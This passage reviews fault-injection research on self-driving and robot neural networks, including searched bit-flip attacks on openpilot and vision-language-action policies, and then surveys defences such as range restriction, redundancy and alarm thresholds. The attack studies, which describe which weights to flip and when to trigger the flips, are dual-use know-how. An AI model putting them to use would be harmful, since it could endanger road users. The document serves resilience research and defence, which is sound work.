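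Jha, Banerjee and colleagues built DriveFI, a tool that injects faults into a complete self-driving system in a simulator. They used it on Nvidia's DriveAV and Baidu's Apollo 3.0. A run counted as hazardous if the car left its lane or came within a metre of an obstacle.

The researchers first corrupted the result of one random graphics-processor instruction in each of 2,400 DriveAV runs. None of the runs was hazardous, although the fault silently changed a steering, throttle or brake command in 1.9% of them and the software crashed or hung in 7.35%.

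Jha and colleagues give three reasons why a wrong output may not cause dangerous motion. Production systems recalculate their commands 60 to 100 times per second, so a wrong command is soon replaced. A Kalman filter and a PID controller also dampen sudden changes, the filter by combining each new measurement with a prediction from earlier ones. Finally, in many situations there is nothing nearby for the vehicle to hit.

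The result is reassuring about random transient faults, but it is based on only about 46 silent errors (1.9% of 2,400 runs). Even if 6% of silent errors were hazardous, the chance of seeing none in 46 would be about one in 20.

Next, the researchers overwrote the outputs of individual software modules, usually with the highest or lowest allowed value. Random faults lasting one frame caused no hazards, but a few runs with faults lasting 10 to 100 frames (about 1.3 to 13 seconds at the simulation's 7.5 frames per second) were hazardous. In one run, DriveAV received a false full-throttle command for 30 frames and compensated by braking. In an Apollo run, a 30-frame fault came too late for the car to stop in time.

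Steering was Apollo's most sensitive output. Faults in it pushed the car outside the range of fault-free driving in 46% of runs, compared with 43% for the lane type, which is a label, and 7% for the throttle. A fault inside the network is more likely to change a continuous output than a label, but once the label is wrong, the planner can act on it just as readily as on a wrong steering angle.

### Searching for the wrong moment

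Jha and colleagues then looked for single-frame faults that would be hazardous. They trained a statistical model to predict how each fault would change the car's motion, and compared the distance the car would need to stop with the distance available. Three Apollo scenarios gave 295,200 combinations of fault and frame. Using the model, they predicted that 561 of these would be hazardous, and 460 of the 561 were hazardous in the simulator.

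That is about one in 640 of all combinations, so a few hundred random trials could easily miss them all. The true share could be higher, because the researchers didn't simulate the combinations that the model predicted would be safe.

The hazardous faults were concentrated in 68 of 7,200 frames. Most of the hazards were accidents involving a pedestrian. The critical moments were typically when the system first detected the pedestrian and when it began to brake. The safety margin was already small at those moments, and a fault that deleted the pedestrian from the system's perception or accelerated the car used it up.

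Few of the critical faults were in steering. Throttle faults that caused a collision made up 24% of the critical faults, while steering faults that caused a lane violation made up 1.4%. This fits the vehicle model, in which one frame of wrong steering barely changes the car's path. The critical steering faults occurred in bends with no car ahead to follow.

### Random weight faults in openpilot

DriveFI's faults end after a set number of frames, whereas a corrupted weight stays wrong for the rest of the drive. Schmedding, Schowitz and colleagues tested corrupted weights in *Strategic Resilience Evaluation of Neural Networks within Autonomous Vehicle Software*. They flipped two bits in one 32-bit weight before each simulated drive, choosing the weight either at random or from those that most affect the network's accuracy.

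The study compared openpilot with Learning by Cheating, a research system that drives without human supervision. Learning by Cheating's network outputs five points along the path ahead, and a controller turns them into steering, throttle and brake commands. Both systems' networks have continuous outputs, so the study includes no comparison with classifiers.

| System and weights hit | Followed too closely | Left the lane | Accident | Returned control to driver |
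|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning by Cheating, random | no car ahead | 5.9% | 5.9% | no driver |
| Learning by Cheating, top 50 | no car ahead | 14% | 14% | no driver |
| Openpilot, random | 2.0% | 0.6% | 0.1% | 21.4% |
| Openpilot, top 50 | 7.9% | 16.3% | 0.5% | 18.3% |

Without faults, neither system had any of these problems except brief lane-line crossings, which the table leaves out. In Learning by Cheating, every hazard ended in an accident.

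Openpilot looks safer because it often returned control to the driver, not because its network was less affected. With random flips, it did this in more than a fifth of drives. In 19.8% of drives, it did so because its model predictive control (MPC) planner found no feasible path. The corrupted predictions were evidently so far off that the planner's problem had no solution.

With faults in the 50 most influential weights, this alert appeared in only 4% of drives, and hazards were much more common. This is probably because the faults produced predictions that were wrong but still possible, so the planner followed them. Since comma.ai has removed the MPC stage for steering, this accidental safeguard may no longer exist in current versions.

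A planner can also make a small error cause a crash. In one Learning by Cheating test, a fault moved one of the five path points during a left turn and left the other four correct. The controller fitted a curve through all five, so the car turned too wide and hit a wall.

Some weight faults have no effect until the situation changes. Learning by Cheating has a separate output branch for each driving command, such as "turn left" or "follow the lane", and uses one at a time. A fault in the left-turn branch has no effect while the car is following the lane, so a short test drive might not reveal it.

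There are too many possible faults to test them all. In *Aspis* (2024), Schmedding, Yang and colleagues count 74 million convolutional weights, or about 2.4 billion bits, in Apollo's 19 networks. At one minute per simulated drive, testing each bit flip once would take about 4,500 years.

### Chosen flips in openpilot

Zhao and colleagues' method, STAFI, searches for the pair of weight flips that most changes the path predicted by openpilot's network. It then triggers those flips at a dangerous moment, such as when the car is closing in on another car or is near a lane line.

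The tests covered four situations in the CARLA driving simulator: a curve, a car ahead that slows down, a car ahead that stops, and another car cutting in. The car driven by openpilot started at 35 miles per hour, 50 metres behind the car in front. Each table row for drives with faults covers 400 drives of up to a minute each.

| Flips | Moment | Unsafe following distance | Lane departure | Forward collision | Side collision |
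|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Random | Random | 0.5% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Random | Chosen | 0.5% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Searched | Random | 31% | 68% | 21.5% | 59% |
| Searched | Chosen | 42.25% | 76% | 24.5% | 61% |

Which bits were flipped mattered far more than when they were flipped. When the bits were chosen by search but flipped at a random moment, the car still left its lane in 68% of drives. Timing was decisive in DriveFI because each fault lasted a single frame and had to coincide with danger. A corrupted weight stays wrong, so the fault is still present when the car eventually reaches a dangerous situation.

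The random flips hit only sign bits, while the search by Zhao and colleagues also used exponent bits. Schmedding and colleagues did not limit their random flips to sign bits. Those flips also caused few hazards, but they often forced openpilot to return control to the driver. Random weight faults are therefore not harmless, even if they rarely cause a crash.

The abstract's claim of "29.56× more" critical faults also needs care because it counts a drive with both hazards twice. The figure is the sum of the two hazard rates, 42.25% and 76%, divided by 4%, the same sum for the best competing method.

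Faults that steered the car to the right caused a lane departure in every drive, after an average of 1.32 seconds. A small steering error could have caused this. In the simple vehicle model, a car at 35 miles per hour moves 0.8 metres sideways in that time if its front wheels are off by about 0.6 degrees (9 degrees at the steering wheel). Such an error would be within every tolerance used in the range-restriction study.

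The researchers repeated part of the test on openpilot 0.10.3, which has a redesigned network and stores its weights in 16 bits. The bit flips found by search led to an unsafe following distance in 35% of drives, lane departures in 50% and forward collisions in 27.5%. They led to no side collisions, and drives without faults had no hazards.

The repeat shows that the weakness isn't specific to the old network, but the experiment was much smaller. It covered two of the four situations, with 20 drives each, and only flips chosen to accelerate the car. With so few drives, the true rate behind the 35% could plausibly be from about 21% to 52%. The researchers did not report results for random flips or steering faults in this version.

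Simulated results of this kind may carry over well to real electronics. Hegde, Selvaraj and colleagues (2026) evaluated soft errors in lane-keeping and lane-centring systems and found that their method's results closely matched those of a hardware-in-the-loop test, in which physical hardware runs as part of the simulation.

### Would the double flips stay silent?

Zhao and colleagues chose double flips because common SECDED memory cannot correct two wrong bits in one word. The memory can detect them, however, and Schmedding and colleagues explain in *Aspis* that it then reports an uncorrectable error and the program stops. That is dangerous in a moving car, but at least the error does not go undetected.

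The search also picks its bits one at a time from 100 weights, so the two flips may be in different memory words. SECDED memory would then correct both. With working error correction, STAFI's faults would be either corrected or reported, so the hazard rates in the table would not apply.

The flips could go unnoticed if the computer had no error-correcting memory or if the software ignored the memory's error report. Error-correcting memory can also miss three or more flips in one word. If a processor fault corrupts a weight before the memory calculates the weight's check bits, those bits match the wrong value.

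Faults with several wrong bits may not be rare. Schmedding and colleagues cite a field study of DDR4, a recent type of memory, in which such faults were as common as single-bit ones. In their tests of Learning by Cheating, flipping three bits caused more hazards than flipping two. Flipping a single exponent bit was worse than either, but SECDED memory corrects single-bit errors.

### Drivers and command limits

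The STAFI accident rates also describe a car without a driver. Zhao and colleagues mention neither a simulated driver who takes over nor limits on steering or acceleration commands, although openpilot requires a driver who is ready to intervene. Schmedding and colleagues found that faults in the 50 most influential weights led to hazards in 22.7% of openpilot drives but to accidents in only 0.5%. They attribute the low accident rate to openpilot returning control to the driver.

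It is unclear how many of the STAFI accidents a driver could prevent. When faults steered the car right, on average it left its lane after 1.32 seconds and crashed after 2.93 seconds. A driver with both hands on the wheel might react in that time, but one who had stopped paying attention probably would not. Limits on how far and how fast the software may turn the wheel would make the car leave its lane more slowly and give the driver more time to react.

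### Accidental and deliberate faults

In STAFI, 76% of drives went wrong after the researchers chose the worst bit flips they could find, so the figure doesn't measure what share of flips would make a drive go wrong. Openpilot's network had about 186 million bits in its convolutional weights, which make about 17 quadrillion possible pairs, so two random flips are extremely unlikely to match any particular pair.

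Many other pairs might do just as much harm, though, and the risk from accidental faults depends on how many there are. This risk is an average:

accidents per hour = silent faults per hour × share of those faults that cause an accident

Random injection estimates the share of faults that cause accidents, provided the injected faults resemble real ones. Zhao and colleagues saw no accidents in 400 drives with random flips at random moments, which is consistent with a true share of up to about 0.75%. A share that high would be far too dangerous if silent faults were common, but could be acceptable if they were rare enough.

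An attacker who can choose which bits to flip is not limited by this average, so the worst case matters more. The attacker still faces practical obstacles, such as gaining access to the computer and reaching the right memory cells. STAFI and the DriveFI search provide little evidence about how often accidental faults cause crashes, but they show that a few faults can be catastrophic even when the average is low. This is also useful for deciding what to protect.

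### Continuous and discrete robot policies

A robot's policy is the part of its software that chooses its actions. A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction as input. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares policies that output continuous movements with one that picks each movement from 256 bins, much as a classifier picks a label. The driving studies lack this comparison.

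They stored the weights as 8-bit integers and tested both random bit flips and flips selected by a search to do the most harm. The table shows how many selected flips it took to reduce the robot's success rate to zero in simulation.

| Policy | How it produces a movement | Chosen flips for 0% success |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | Continuous, in one step | 1 |
| OpenVLA | Highest-scoring of 256 bins | 1–5 |
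| π<sub>0</sub> | Continuous, refined in ten steps | about 100 |
| π<sub>0.5</sub> | Continuous, refined in steps | 300 |

The discrete policy was almost as fragile as the most fragile continuous one, and the two most robust policies were both continuous. Picking actions from bins therefore gives little protection against deliberately chosen bit flips, because a search can find flips that raise a wrong bin's score above the correct one's.

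Flipping 300 random bits had little effect on either type. The discrete OpenVLA succeeded in 90% of attempts on average, about the same as without faults, and the continuous OpenVLA-OFT's movements hardly changed. This doesn't contradict the higher failure rates of steering networks in fixed-point tests, because a flip in an 8-bit weight can cause only a limited error. When Gao and colleagues stored OpenVLA-OFT's weights in a 16-bit floating-point format, ten or more random flips produced NaNs.

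The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of output type, because the π models have about 3.3 billion parameters, the OpenVLA models have about 7 billion, and their designs differ in many other ways. The refinement steps may reduce errors, but the experiments don't establish that this is why the π models lasted longer.

The size of the error on a single step predicted failure poorly. Three chosen flips reduced the discrete policy's success rate to zero while changing its movements by 0.105. The paper calls that change modest, although it is 62% of the policy's normal movement size. Three flips changed the movements of π<sub>0</sub> by 57% of their normal size, yet it took about 30 flips to halve its success rate. As with a car, failure depends on whether later actions correct the error or add to it. The simulated tasks ran for about 200 steps, and in the set with the longest tasks a single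 chosen flip was enough to cause failure.

Gao and colleagues also tested π<sub>0.5</sub> on a real arm that had to put a block in a bowl. They imitated 100 bit flips by changing the model's weights in software. The arm succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts without faults, 16 of 20 with random flips and none of 20 with deliberately chosen flips. The random flips were in different layers and bit positions from the chosen ones, so part of the difference may come from those locations rather than the exact choice of bits.

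Many robot policies plan several movements at once, which can prolong the effect of a transient fault. OpenVLA-OFT outputs eight steps at a time, so one faulty calculation can spoil all eight before the policy uses the next camera image. In *FATCAT* (2026), one-off faults caused a real robot arm to make some large erratic movements, and later fault-free plans brought it back within about two seconds.

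### Policies that keep learning

Some robots keep learning while they operate. In reinforcement learning, a system learns from rewards which actions work best. One common method, Q-learning, stores an estimated value for each action in each situation and usually picks the action with the highest value. *Fault Injection Attacks on Q-Learning* (2026) notes that deliberate hardware faults in such systems have received little attention, and that earlier work on navigation tested accidental faults.

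Q-learning, like a classifier, has a margin between its best option and the next best, so a small error in a stored value often leaves the choice of action unchanged. But learning can spread a large error to other stored values. Each update moves a stored value part of the way towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. If a fault raises one action's value to 1,000, then with a learning rate of 0.5 and a discount of 0.9, a single update adds about 450 to the value of an action that leads to the faulty one.

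Learning can also repair the damage if the error makes a value too high, because the robot keeps trying that action, sees poor results and halves the error each time. If the value is too low, the robot may rarely try the action again, so the error can remain. In a discrete policy that keeps learning, a single transient fault can therefore keep affecting behaviour after the hardware has returned to normal.

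## Limiting internal values, and why it helps classifiers more

The most harmful bit flips usually make an internal value much larger than any the network produces in normal operation. Range restriction limits activations to their normal range, which turns a huge error into a moderate one. A classifier can often still choose the same class after a moderate error because the top class's score leads the others by a margin, but the same error still changes a steering network's output angle.

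### How Ranger works

Ranger, the tool Chen and colleagues built for their range-restriction study, first needs the normal range of each activation layer. Some activation functions have fixed limits, such as −1 and 1 for tanh, but ReLU has no upper limit. Chen and colleagues therefore ran each fault-free network on about 20% of its training data and recorded the smallest and largest values in each layer. For VGG16, this took 186,056 images and about an hour. The maximum soon stopped rising as they added images, so a larger sample would probably have changed little.

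Ranger then adds a check after each activation layer. It lowers any value above the recorded maximum to that maximum and raises any value below the minimum to that minimum.

A fault can also occur between two activation layers, so Ranger applies the same limits to a pooling or reshaping step that directly follows an activation layer. Correct values stay within these limits because such steps only select, average or rearrange them. When a concatenation joins the outputs of two activation layers, Ranger uses the lower of their two minimums and the higher of their two maximums.

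Chen and colleagues give an example of why the extra limits matter. One activation layer has an upper limit of 10, and the next has a limit of 1,000. Max pooling between them should give 2, but a bit flip adds 1,024, making it 1,026. A convolution then copies this value into all its outputs. If only the activation layers have limits, the second one cuts each copy to 1,000. If pooling has a limit too, Ranger cuts the value to 10 before the convolution copies it.

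Without faults, Ranger did not reduce the accuracy of any of the eight networks. In VGG16, normal values exceeded a limit in only 5 of 50,000 cases, and Ranger trims such values instead of deleting them. The checks increase the number of arithmetic operations by 0.53% on average. The measured time per image also rose only slightly, by about 2.4%, from 9.41 to 9.64 milliseconds.

### The error that remains

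Suppose the faulty value is an activation entering the final layer of the earlier "truck" classifier, whose fault-free logits are 8, 5 and 1. Each unit of error adds 0.6 to "truck" and 0.9 to "car". In the matching steering network, each unit adds 2 degrees to the steering angle.

| Limits | Value (correct: 2) | Label | Angle error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,026 | car (wrong) | 2,048° |
| Activation layers only | 1,000 | car (wrong) | 1,996° |
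| Activation layers and pooling | 10 | truck (correct) | 16° |

With the limit of 10, "truck" still has the higher score, 12.8 to 12.2, so the classifier's answer is correct. The steering error is more than a hundred times smaller than before, but it still exceeds a tolerance of 15 degrees.

*A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals* (Ma and Bloom, 2026) gives a related reason why clipping suits classifiers better. Late in a classifier's training, the final activations for images of the same class cluster tightly around a common pattern, so the label depends mostly on that pattern rather than the size of the values. If a disturbance halves every activation entering the final layer, it also halves every logit, ignoring the layer's bias terms, and the label stays the same. In a steering network, the same disturbance turns a 20-degree command into one of about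 10 degrees.

A classifier's designer can also try to widen the margin, which is not an option for a steering network. *RangeGuard* (2026) cites an experiment in which larger margins made image classifiers less sensitive to activation faults.

### Failure rates with Ranger

Ranger greatly reduced silent data corruption in both image classifiers and steering networks, but the reduction was much smaller in Dave than in the other networks. The steering rates in the table are averages over the four tolerances from 15 to 120 degrees.

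| Network | SDC rate with Ranger | Share of SDCs prevented | SDCs prevented per 100 faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six classifiers | 0.44% | 97% | 14.5 |
| Comma.ai | 0.49% | 98% | 24.5 |
| Dave, output in radians | 7.35% | 64% | 13.1 |
| Dave, output in degrees | about 4.5% | 80% | about 18 |

The rate for the Dave model in degrees is calculated from the paper's headline result that Ranger lowers the steering networks' average SDC rate from 23.76% to 2.49%. The first number is the average for Comma.ai and the retrained Dave. If the second is also their average, the retrained Dave's rate must be 2 × 2.49 − 0.49 = 4.49%. With the original Dave, the averages would be 22.70% and 3.92%, so the headline result makes the protected steering networks look better than the main experiment does.

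The Comma.ai results count against the claim that clipping helps classifiers more. With Ranger, its SDC rate is almost the same as the classifiers', and Ranger prevented more SDCs per 100 faults in Comma.ai than in the classifiers. A continuous output therefore doesn't always make clipping less effective. However, the lowest tolerance in these tests was 15 degrees, so clipping may have left many smaller errors that did not count as failures.

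Many of the errors that remained in Dave with Ranger were large. In the original model, 4.01% of faults still moved the steering angle by more than 120 degrees, and 2.23% did so in the retrained model. Chen and colleagues attribute the problem to the original model's arctangent output, but the retrained model's SDC rate is still about ten times the classifiers'. A wide normal range of internal values could be another cause, since it lets large errors through.

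The study's comparison with other protection methods gives Ranger's coverage as 97.05%. This is the classifiers' result, so it overstates the protection for Dave.

### Several flips at once

In the multiple-flip tests, the protected classifiers averaged an SDC rate of 0.87%, which barely changed as the number of flips rose. The protected steering networks averaged 6.97%, and their rate increased with the number of flips. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to how exact a steering angle must be.

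This fits the margin argument but is not strong additional evidence for it, because the classifiers' rate starts near zero and has little room to grow. LeNet, for example, had no SDCs with Ranger in the single-flip test.

More flips would raise the steering networks' failure rate even if the errors never combined. If each flip independently had the single-flip failure rate of 3.92%, the rates for two to five flips would average about 13%. With the headline rate of 2.49% instead, they would average about 8%. The measured rate of 6.97% is below both, so these results don't show clipped errors combining to cause failures that none of them would cause alone.

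Without protection, the steering networks' multiple-flip rate was 1.2 times the classifiers'. With Ranger, it was eight times the classifiers', although the absolute gap shrank from about 11 percentage points to 6.

### Tighter limits

A lower limit leaves a smaller error after a fault, but it also clips more correct values. Chen and colleagues measured this trade-off on the retrained Dave by setting the limit at a percentile of the recorded activations instead of the maximum. At the 99.9th percentile, for example, Ranger clips the top 0.1% of values.

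| Upper limit | Average SDC rate | Root-mean-square error without faults | Average error without faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.54% | 6.07° | 2.65° |
| Maximum | about 4.5% | 6.07° | 2.65° |
| 99.9th percentile | 2.9% | 8.57° | 2.88° |

Most of the drop in the SDC rate, from 22.54% to about 4.5%, comes from the limit at the maximum, which does not reduce accuracy. The tighter limit removes only about 1.6 percentage points more, but it helps most with the worst errors. Deviations above 120 degrees fall from 2.23% of faults to 0.27%.

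Chen and colleagues call the loss of accuracy marginal, which is reasonable for the average error (up 9%) but not for the root-mean-square error (up 41%). The second increase is much larger, so the clipping must make a few frames much worse. In the simplest case, it adds error only to some frames where the predicted angle was exactly right, and the two increases then imply that about one frame in 700 is wrong by almost 160 degrees. These could be sharp turns, where the correct angle is large and some activations may be unusually high.

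The tighter limit affects every drive but helps only when a fault occurs. At 30 frames per second, one frame in 700 is about one every 23 seconds, although the bad frames would probably cluster in certain bends. Hardware faults are far rarer than that, so for a car the tighter limit would probably do more harm than good. At the 99th and 98th percentiles, the root-mean-square error rises to 12.37 and 13.94 degrees, above the original Dave's 9.81.

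### Resetting outliers to zero

Clipping methods can also replace an out-of-range value with zero. *FT-ClipAct* (Hoang, Hanif and Shafique, 2019) used a version of ReLU that does this in image classifiers with faulty weights. Each layer's limit was tuned by testing the classifier's accuracy over a range of fault rates, and the best limit was always below the largest normal value. At a fault rate of five in ten million, AlexNet with this protection was right 69.36% of the time, compared with 51.16% without protection and 72.8% without faults.

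When Chen and colleagues tried zeroing on VGG-16, the network misclassified three of five images. Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021) got much better results in *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, which tested VGG-16, AlexNet and ResNet-50 in FP32 on 1,000 images. Zeroing reduced the SDC rate to about 1% or less for weight faults and below 0.5% for activation faults. Ranger did much worse on weight faults, especially in VGG-16 and AlexNet. Five images are too few to outweigh these results, although the two studies also used different number formats.

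Zeroing probably works better than Ranger for weight faults because one wrong weight can corrupt a whole output grid. Ranger then sets much of the grid to the maximum, as if the kernel's pattern appeared strongly all over the image. Zeroing removes the pattern, and the classifier can often still classify the image correctly using the other patterns.

Geissler and colleagues call this family of methods activation range supervision, and they tested three further ways to replace an out-of-range value:

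- **Rescaling** maps the large values in a grid back into the normal range in proportion to their size. It was better than Ranger for weight faults but worse for activation faults.
- **Backflip** estimates the original value from the size of the faulty one. If a value is more than 2<sup>64</sup> times the limit, the top exponent bit must have flipped, so the original was below 2 and Backflip uses zero. It uses 2 for values between twice the limit and that point, and the limit itself for values just above the limit. It worked about as well as zeroing.
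- **Averaging** takes the mean of the layer's undamaged grids at the same position. It worked well for weight faults but less well for many activation faults at once.

All of these tests used classifiers, and the best replacement could be different for a steering network. For example, an activation might have a limit of 10 and a weight of 2 degrees per unit. If the correct value is 0.5, Ranger leaves an error of 19 degrees, while zeroing leaves an error of 1 degree. If the correct value is 9, Ranger leaves 2 degrees and zeroing leaves 18. Most activations are close to zero, which favours zeroing on average, but zeroing would do more harm than Ranger on frames that need large activations.

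Zeroing is also riskier when there is no fault. If an unusual bend produces a correct activation of 10.2, Ranger shifts the angle by 0.4 degrees and zeroing shifts it by 20.4. Geissler and colleagues avoided this problem by checking that no fault-free test image went out of range, but a car will eventually meet scenes unlike those in its training data.

### Bounded activation functions

A designer can also build the limit into the activation function, as with tanh. Chen and colleagues compared Ranger with an earlier proposal to replace ReLU with tanh, and found that using tanh prevented only about 32% of SDCs. One reason is that a fault can occur after the tanh function, where its limit no longer applies.

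For deviations above 120 degrees, the reported rates are 4.76% to 9.48% for the steering networks with tanh and 0% to 0.27% with Ranger. But the 0.27% is for the retrained Dave with the tighter limit. The original Dave's rate with Ranger was 4.01%, so Ranger's advantage over tanh may be small in that model.

Other functions grow slowly instead of levelling off. *A Case for Application-Aware Space Radiation Tolerance in Orbital Computing* (2024) proposes LogClip, which grows with the logarithm of its input and returns zero when that logarithm exceeds a set ceiling. With a ceiling of 6, inputs of 10 and 100 give about 2.4 and 4.6, and an input of 1,000 gives zero. LogClip therefore shrinks even errors that are too small to reach the ceiling. It has to be in place from the start of training, whereas Ranger works on a network that is already trained.

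Bounded activation functions do not remove NaNs. *Balancing Robustness and Efficiency in Embedded DNNs Through Activation Function Selection* (2025) tested the sigmoid and a simplified version of it in a network that labels every pixel of an image. Both limited how large errors could grow. Almost all the remaining errors after flips in the top exponent bit came from parameters between 1 and 2 in magnitude, which the flip turns into NaN.

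### Tests on regression networks in 2026

Ma and Bloom tested these methods on networks with continuous outputs. They trained small, fully connected networks for six tasks, including predicting house prices, the distances of galaxies and the remaining life of jet engines. They flipped bits in the stored 8-bit weights, often several neighbouring bits at once, and measured how much the prediction error grew.

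The table shows the median increase in error over the six tasks, relative to an unprotected network. A value of 1 means the protection had no effect. ReLU6 is ReLU with an upper limit of 6.

| Protection | Up to 1% of weight bits flipped | Full range tested |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping at the normal range | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ranger | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| LogClip | 1.07 | 0.90 |
| ReLU6 and training with faults | 0.88 | 0.93 |
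| SECDED memory | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Projection Healing | 0.76 | 0.72 |

Clipping and Ranger had almost no effect, and the number format is probably a large part of the reason. A flipped 8-bit weight stays within the format's range, so it rarely produces the huge values that clipping is meant to stop. Ma and Bloom note that their version of Ranger became equivalent to plain clipping for this reason. They did not test classifiers under the same conditions, so their results can't show how much of the problem comes from the outputs being continuous.

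The tests also used far more faults than a car would face. The lowest level they tested was 0.05% of the weight bits, or about 70 to 280 flipped bits, depending on the network. They estimate that in electronics at an altitude of 12 kilometres, only 0.00004% of bits would flip over 10,000 hours, which is less than one bit in any of these networks. They conclude that their protection isn't worthwhile for ordinary aircraft or for use on the ground.

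Ma and Bloom propose Projection Healing, which rebuilds damaged values instead of limiting them. During training, it pushes the weights and activations towards a small set of smooth patterns. When the network runs, the software detects values that don't fit these patterns and recalculates them from the other values. This should suit a regression network better than limiting does, because it tries to restore each value's correct size.

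However, the method needs about 2.5 to 3.4 times as much arithmetic when inputs are processed one at a time, as they are in a steering network. It also raised the fault-free error by 11.8% in one of the six tasks, though the median increase was 0.3%. The networks tested had at most about 70,000 parameters and no convolutional layers, so the method's benefit for a network like Dave is unknown.

### Errors within the normal range

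Range restriction has no effect on a wrong value that is still within the limits. This limitation rarely matters in classifiers, at least in FP32. Geissler and colleagues found that when every activation stayed in its normal range, a fault changed the label in at most about 2 of 10,000 cases. Out-of-range values accompanied about 99% or more of the SDCs, so checking for them is also a good way to detect SDCs.

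This result isn't guaranteed for a steering network. If a fault changes an activation from 2 to 9 in a layer with a limit of 10, no check detects it. In the example above, the label stays correct, but the steering angle is off by 14 degrees. Errors that stay within the limit should be more common in integer and fixed-point formats than in FP32.

The wider a layer's normal range, the larger an error can be without being detected. In tests by Geissler and colleagues, the layers' upper limits ranged from 1 to 45 in ResNet-50 and from 20 to 360 in VGG-16. A single limit for a whole layer must also allow for its most active neuron. *FitAct* (2021) argues that this leaves many faults uncorrected, and gives each neuron its own limit instead. In the same example, if a neuron never normally exceeds 1, its own limit would reduce the largest possible steering error from about 20 degrees to 2. Steering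 networks could benefit from this more than classifiers do, but the narrower limits would also clip more correct values in unusual scenes.

Clipping, like an arctangent output, can make a fault harder to notice. In the first example, Ranger turns an impossible 2,048-degree error into a plausible 16-degree error. The software should therefore record out-of-range values as well as clip them.

Faults in the last layer remain a problem because the normal range of the final output includes every angle the car may need. If the training data contain angles from −180 to 180 degrees, a limit stops a command of 57,000 degrees but not a fault that turns 5 degrees into 150. Chen and colleagues confirmed that restricting the last layer's values does not effectively prevent SDCs, and suggested running that layer twice instead.

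## Detecting a wrong command that looks normal

A simple check can reject a NaN or an impossible steering angle, but a command of 26 degrees looks normal even if the correct angle is 10. A plain regression network outputs only the angle, with no measure of its reliability. To catch the error, the system has to compare the angle with something else, such as a second calculation or the car's recent motion.

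### Confidence and uncertainty as fault alarms

A classifier does output a kind of confidence. It usually converts its logits into probabilities with the softmax function,

*p<sub>k</sub>* = *e*<sup>*z<sub>k</sub>*</sup> / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *e*<sup>*z<sub>j</sub>*</sup>

and the highest probability is the confidence. The table applies this to the earlier example, in which a fault adds a deviation to one activation and the correct label is "truck".

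| Deviation | Label | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | truck | 95% |
| 4 | truck | 86% |
| 8 | truck | 65% |
| 12 | car | 65% |
| 40 | car | 99.99% |

An alarm that goes off when confidence falls below 80% catches the wrong label at a deviation of 12 but misses the one at 40, where confidence in the wrong label is nearly 100%. It also goes off at a deviation of 8, where the label is still right, and on blurred images without a fault. Confidence is therefore a poor alarm for very large errors. It should work better alongside range restriction, which leaves mostly moderate errors.

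Some regression networks also output an uncertainty, for example "10 degrees, give or take 2". The network learns to raise the uncertainty for confusing images, not for hardware faults. Both outputs depend on the same activations, so a fault can shift the angle by 8 degrees and leave the uncertainty at 2, or lower it. A fault in the final sum that produces the angle doesn't affect the uncertainty.

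Another way to estimate uncertainty is to run the network several times with random parts switched off and measure how much the steering angles differ. A transient fault in one run stands out, but a corrupted weight can shift most of the runs in the same direction. Separately trained networks don't share their weights, so their disagreement is a better sign of a fault, but each one needs its own memory and computing time. Geissler and colleagues mention using a companion network to detect faults from the main network's internal values.

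Uncertainty is more useful when the input never changes. *Few-Shot Testing* (2024) describes a test that measures a network's uncertainty on one stored input and reports a fault if it is too high. The test detected 98.9% to 100% of bit-flip cases in one image classifier. The networks were memristive, which means they store weights as electrical resistances, so the figures may not apply to ordinary memory. A steering network could use a simpler version that occasionally runs a stored frame and compares the angle with the recorded one. This would miss transient faults in other frames, and wrong weights that are multiplied by zero when the network processes the stored frame.

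### Two or three copies

The most general method is to run the whole network twice and compare the angles. If they differ, at least one is wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which. Triple modular redundancy (TMR) runs three copies and takes a majority vote. *Efficient Triple Modular Redundancy for Reliability Enhancement of DNNs Using Explainable AI* (Soroush, Shirazi and Raji, 2025) puts its resource overhead at 200%.

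Three copies seldom output exactly the same steering angle, so the software can take the middle value instead of voting. If the copies output 10.0, 10.1 and 37 degrees, the middle value is 10.1, while the average is about 19. As long as only one copy is faulty, the middle value lies within the range of the two healthy outputs.

Running the copies one after another on the same chip saves hardware but takes longer. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that a self-driving car must process each frame within 33 milliseconds. A network that needs 15 milliseconds can run twice in that time but not three times.

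Running the network twice on one chip also misses faults that affect both runs. A corrupted weight gives both runs the same wrong angle, and so does a stuck circuit if both runs use it for the same operations. Using separate chips avoids this problem, but a single disturbance can still affect both. *SafeDM* gives the example of a brief voltage drop that affects two processor cores identically because they are in the same state. It proposes a hardware monitor that measures how much the cores' data and instructions differ, to keep such a failure from going unnoticed.

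### Choosing the alarm threshold

Even two healthy copies can output slightly different angles if their processors add the same numbers in a different order, because computers round after every addition. For example, with three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding 0.4 again still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101 after rounding. Differences in timing can make the angles differ further.

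The system needs an alarm threshold, the largest difference between the copies' steering angles that it will ignore. Suppose that without a fault this difference follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 degree, and that the system compares 30 pairs of angles per second. The table shows how often each threshold would cause a false alarm and how likely it would be to catch a fault that adds 5 degrees to one copy's angle for a single frame.

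| Alarm threshold | False alarms | Chance of catching a 5° error |
|---|---|---|
| 3° | about 290 per hour | 98% |
| 4° | about 7 per hour | 84% |
| 5° | one every 16 hours | 50% |
| 6° | one every 4,700 hours | 16% |

If a 5-degree error persists, the system has another chance to detect it on each frame. If the healthy differences were independent from frame to frame, the 6-degree threshold would detect the error within half a second over 90% of the time. In that half second, a car travelling at 25 m/s would move about 17 centimetres sideways. But successive differences tend to be similar, so detection would take longer. Real differences may also include more extreme values than a normal distribution, which would cause more false alarms.

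If the healthy copies agreed ten times more closely, the thresholds in the table could be a tenth as large with the same number of false alarms. If the arithmetic were exactly reproducible, the threshold could be zero. A classifier mostly avoids this problem because two copies with slightly different logits usually still choose the same label.

### Duplicating only the sensitive parts

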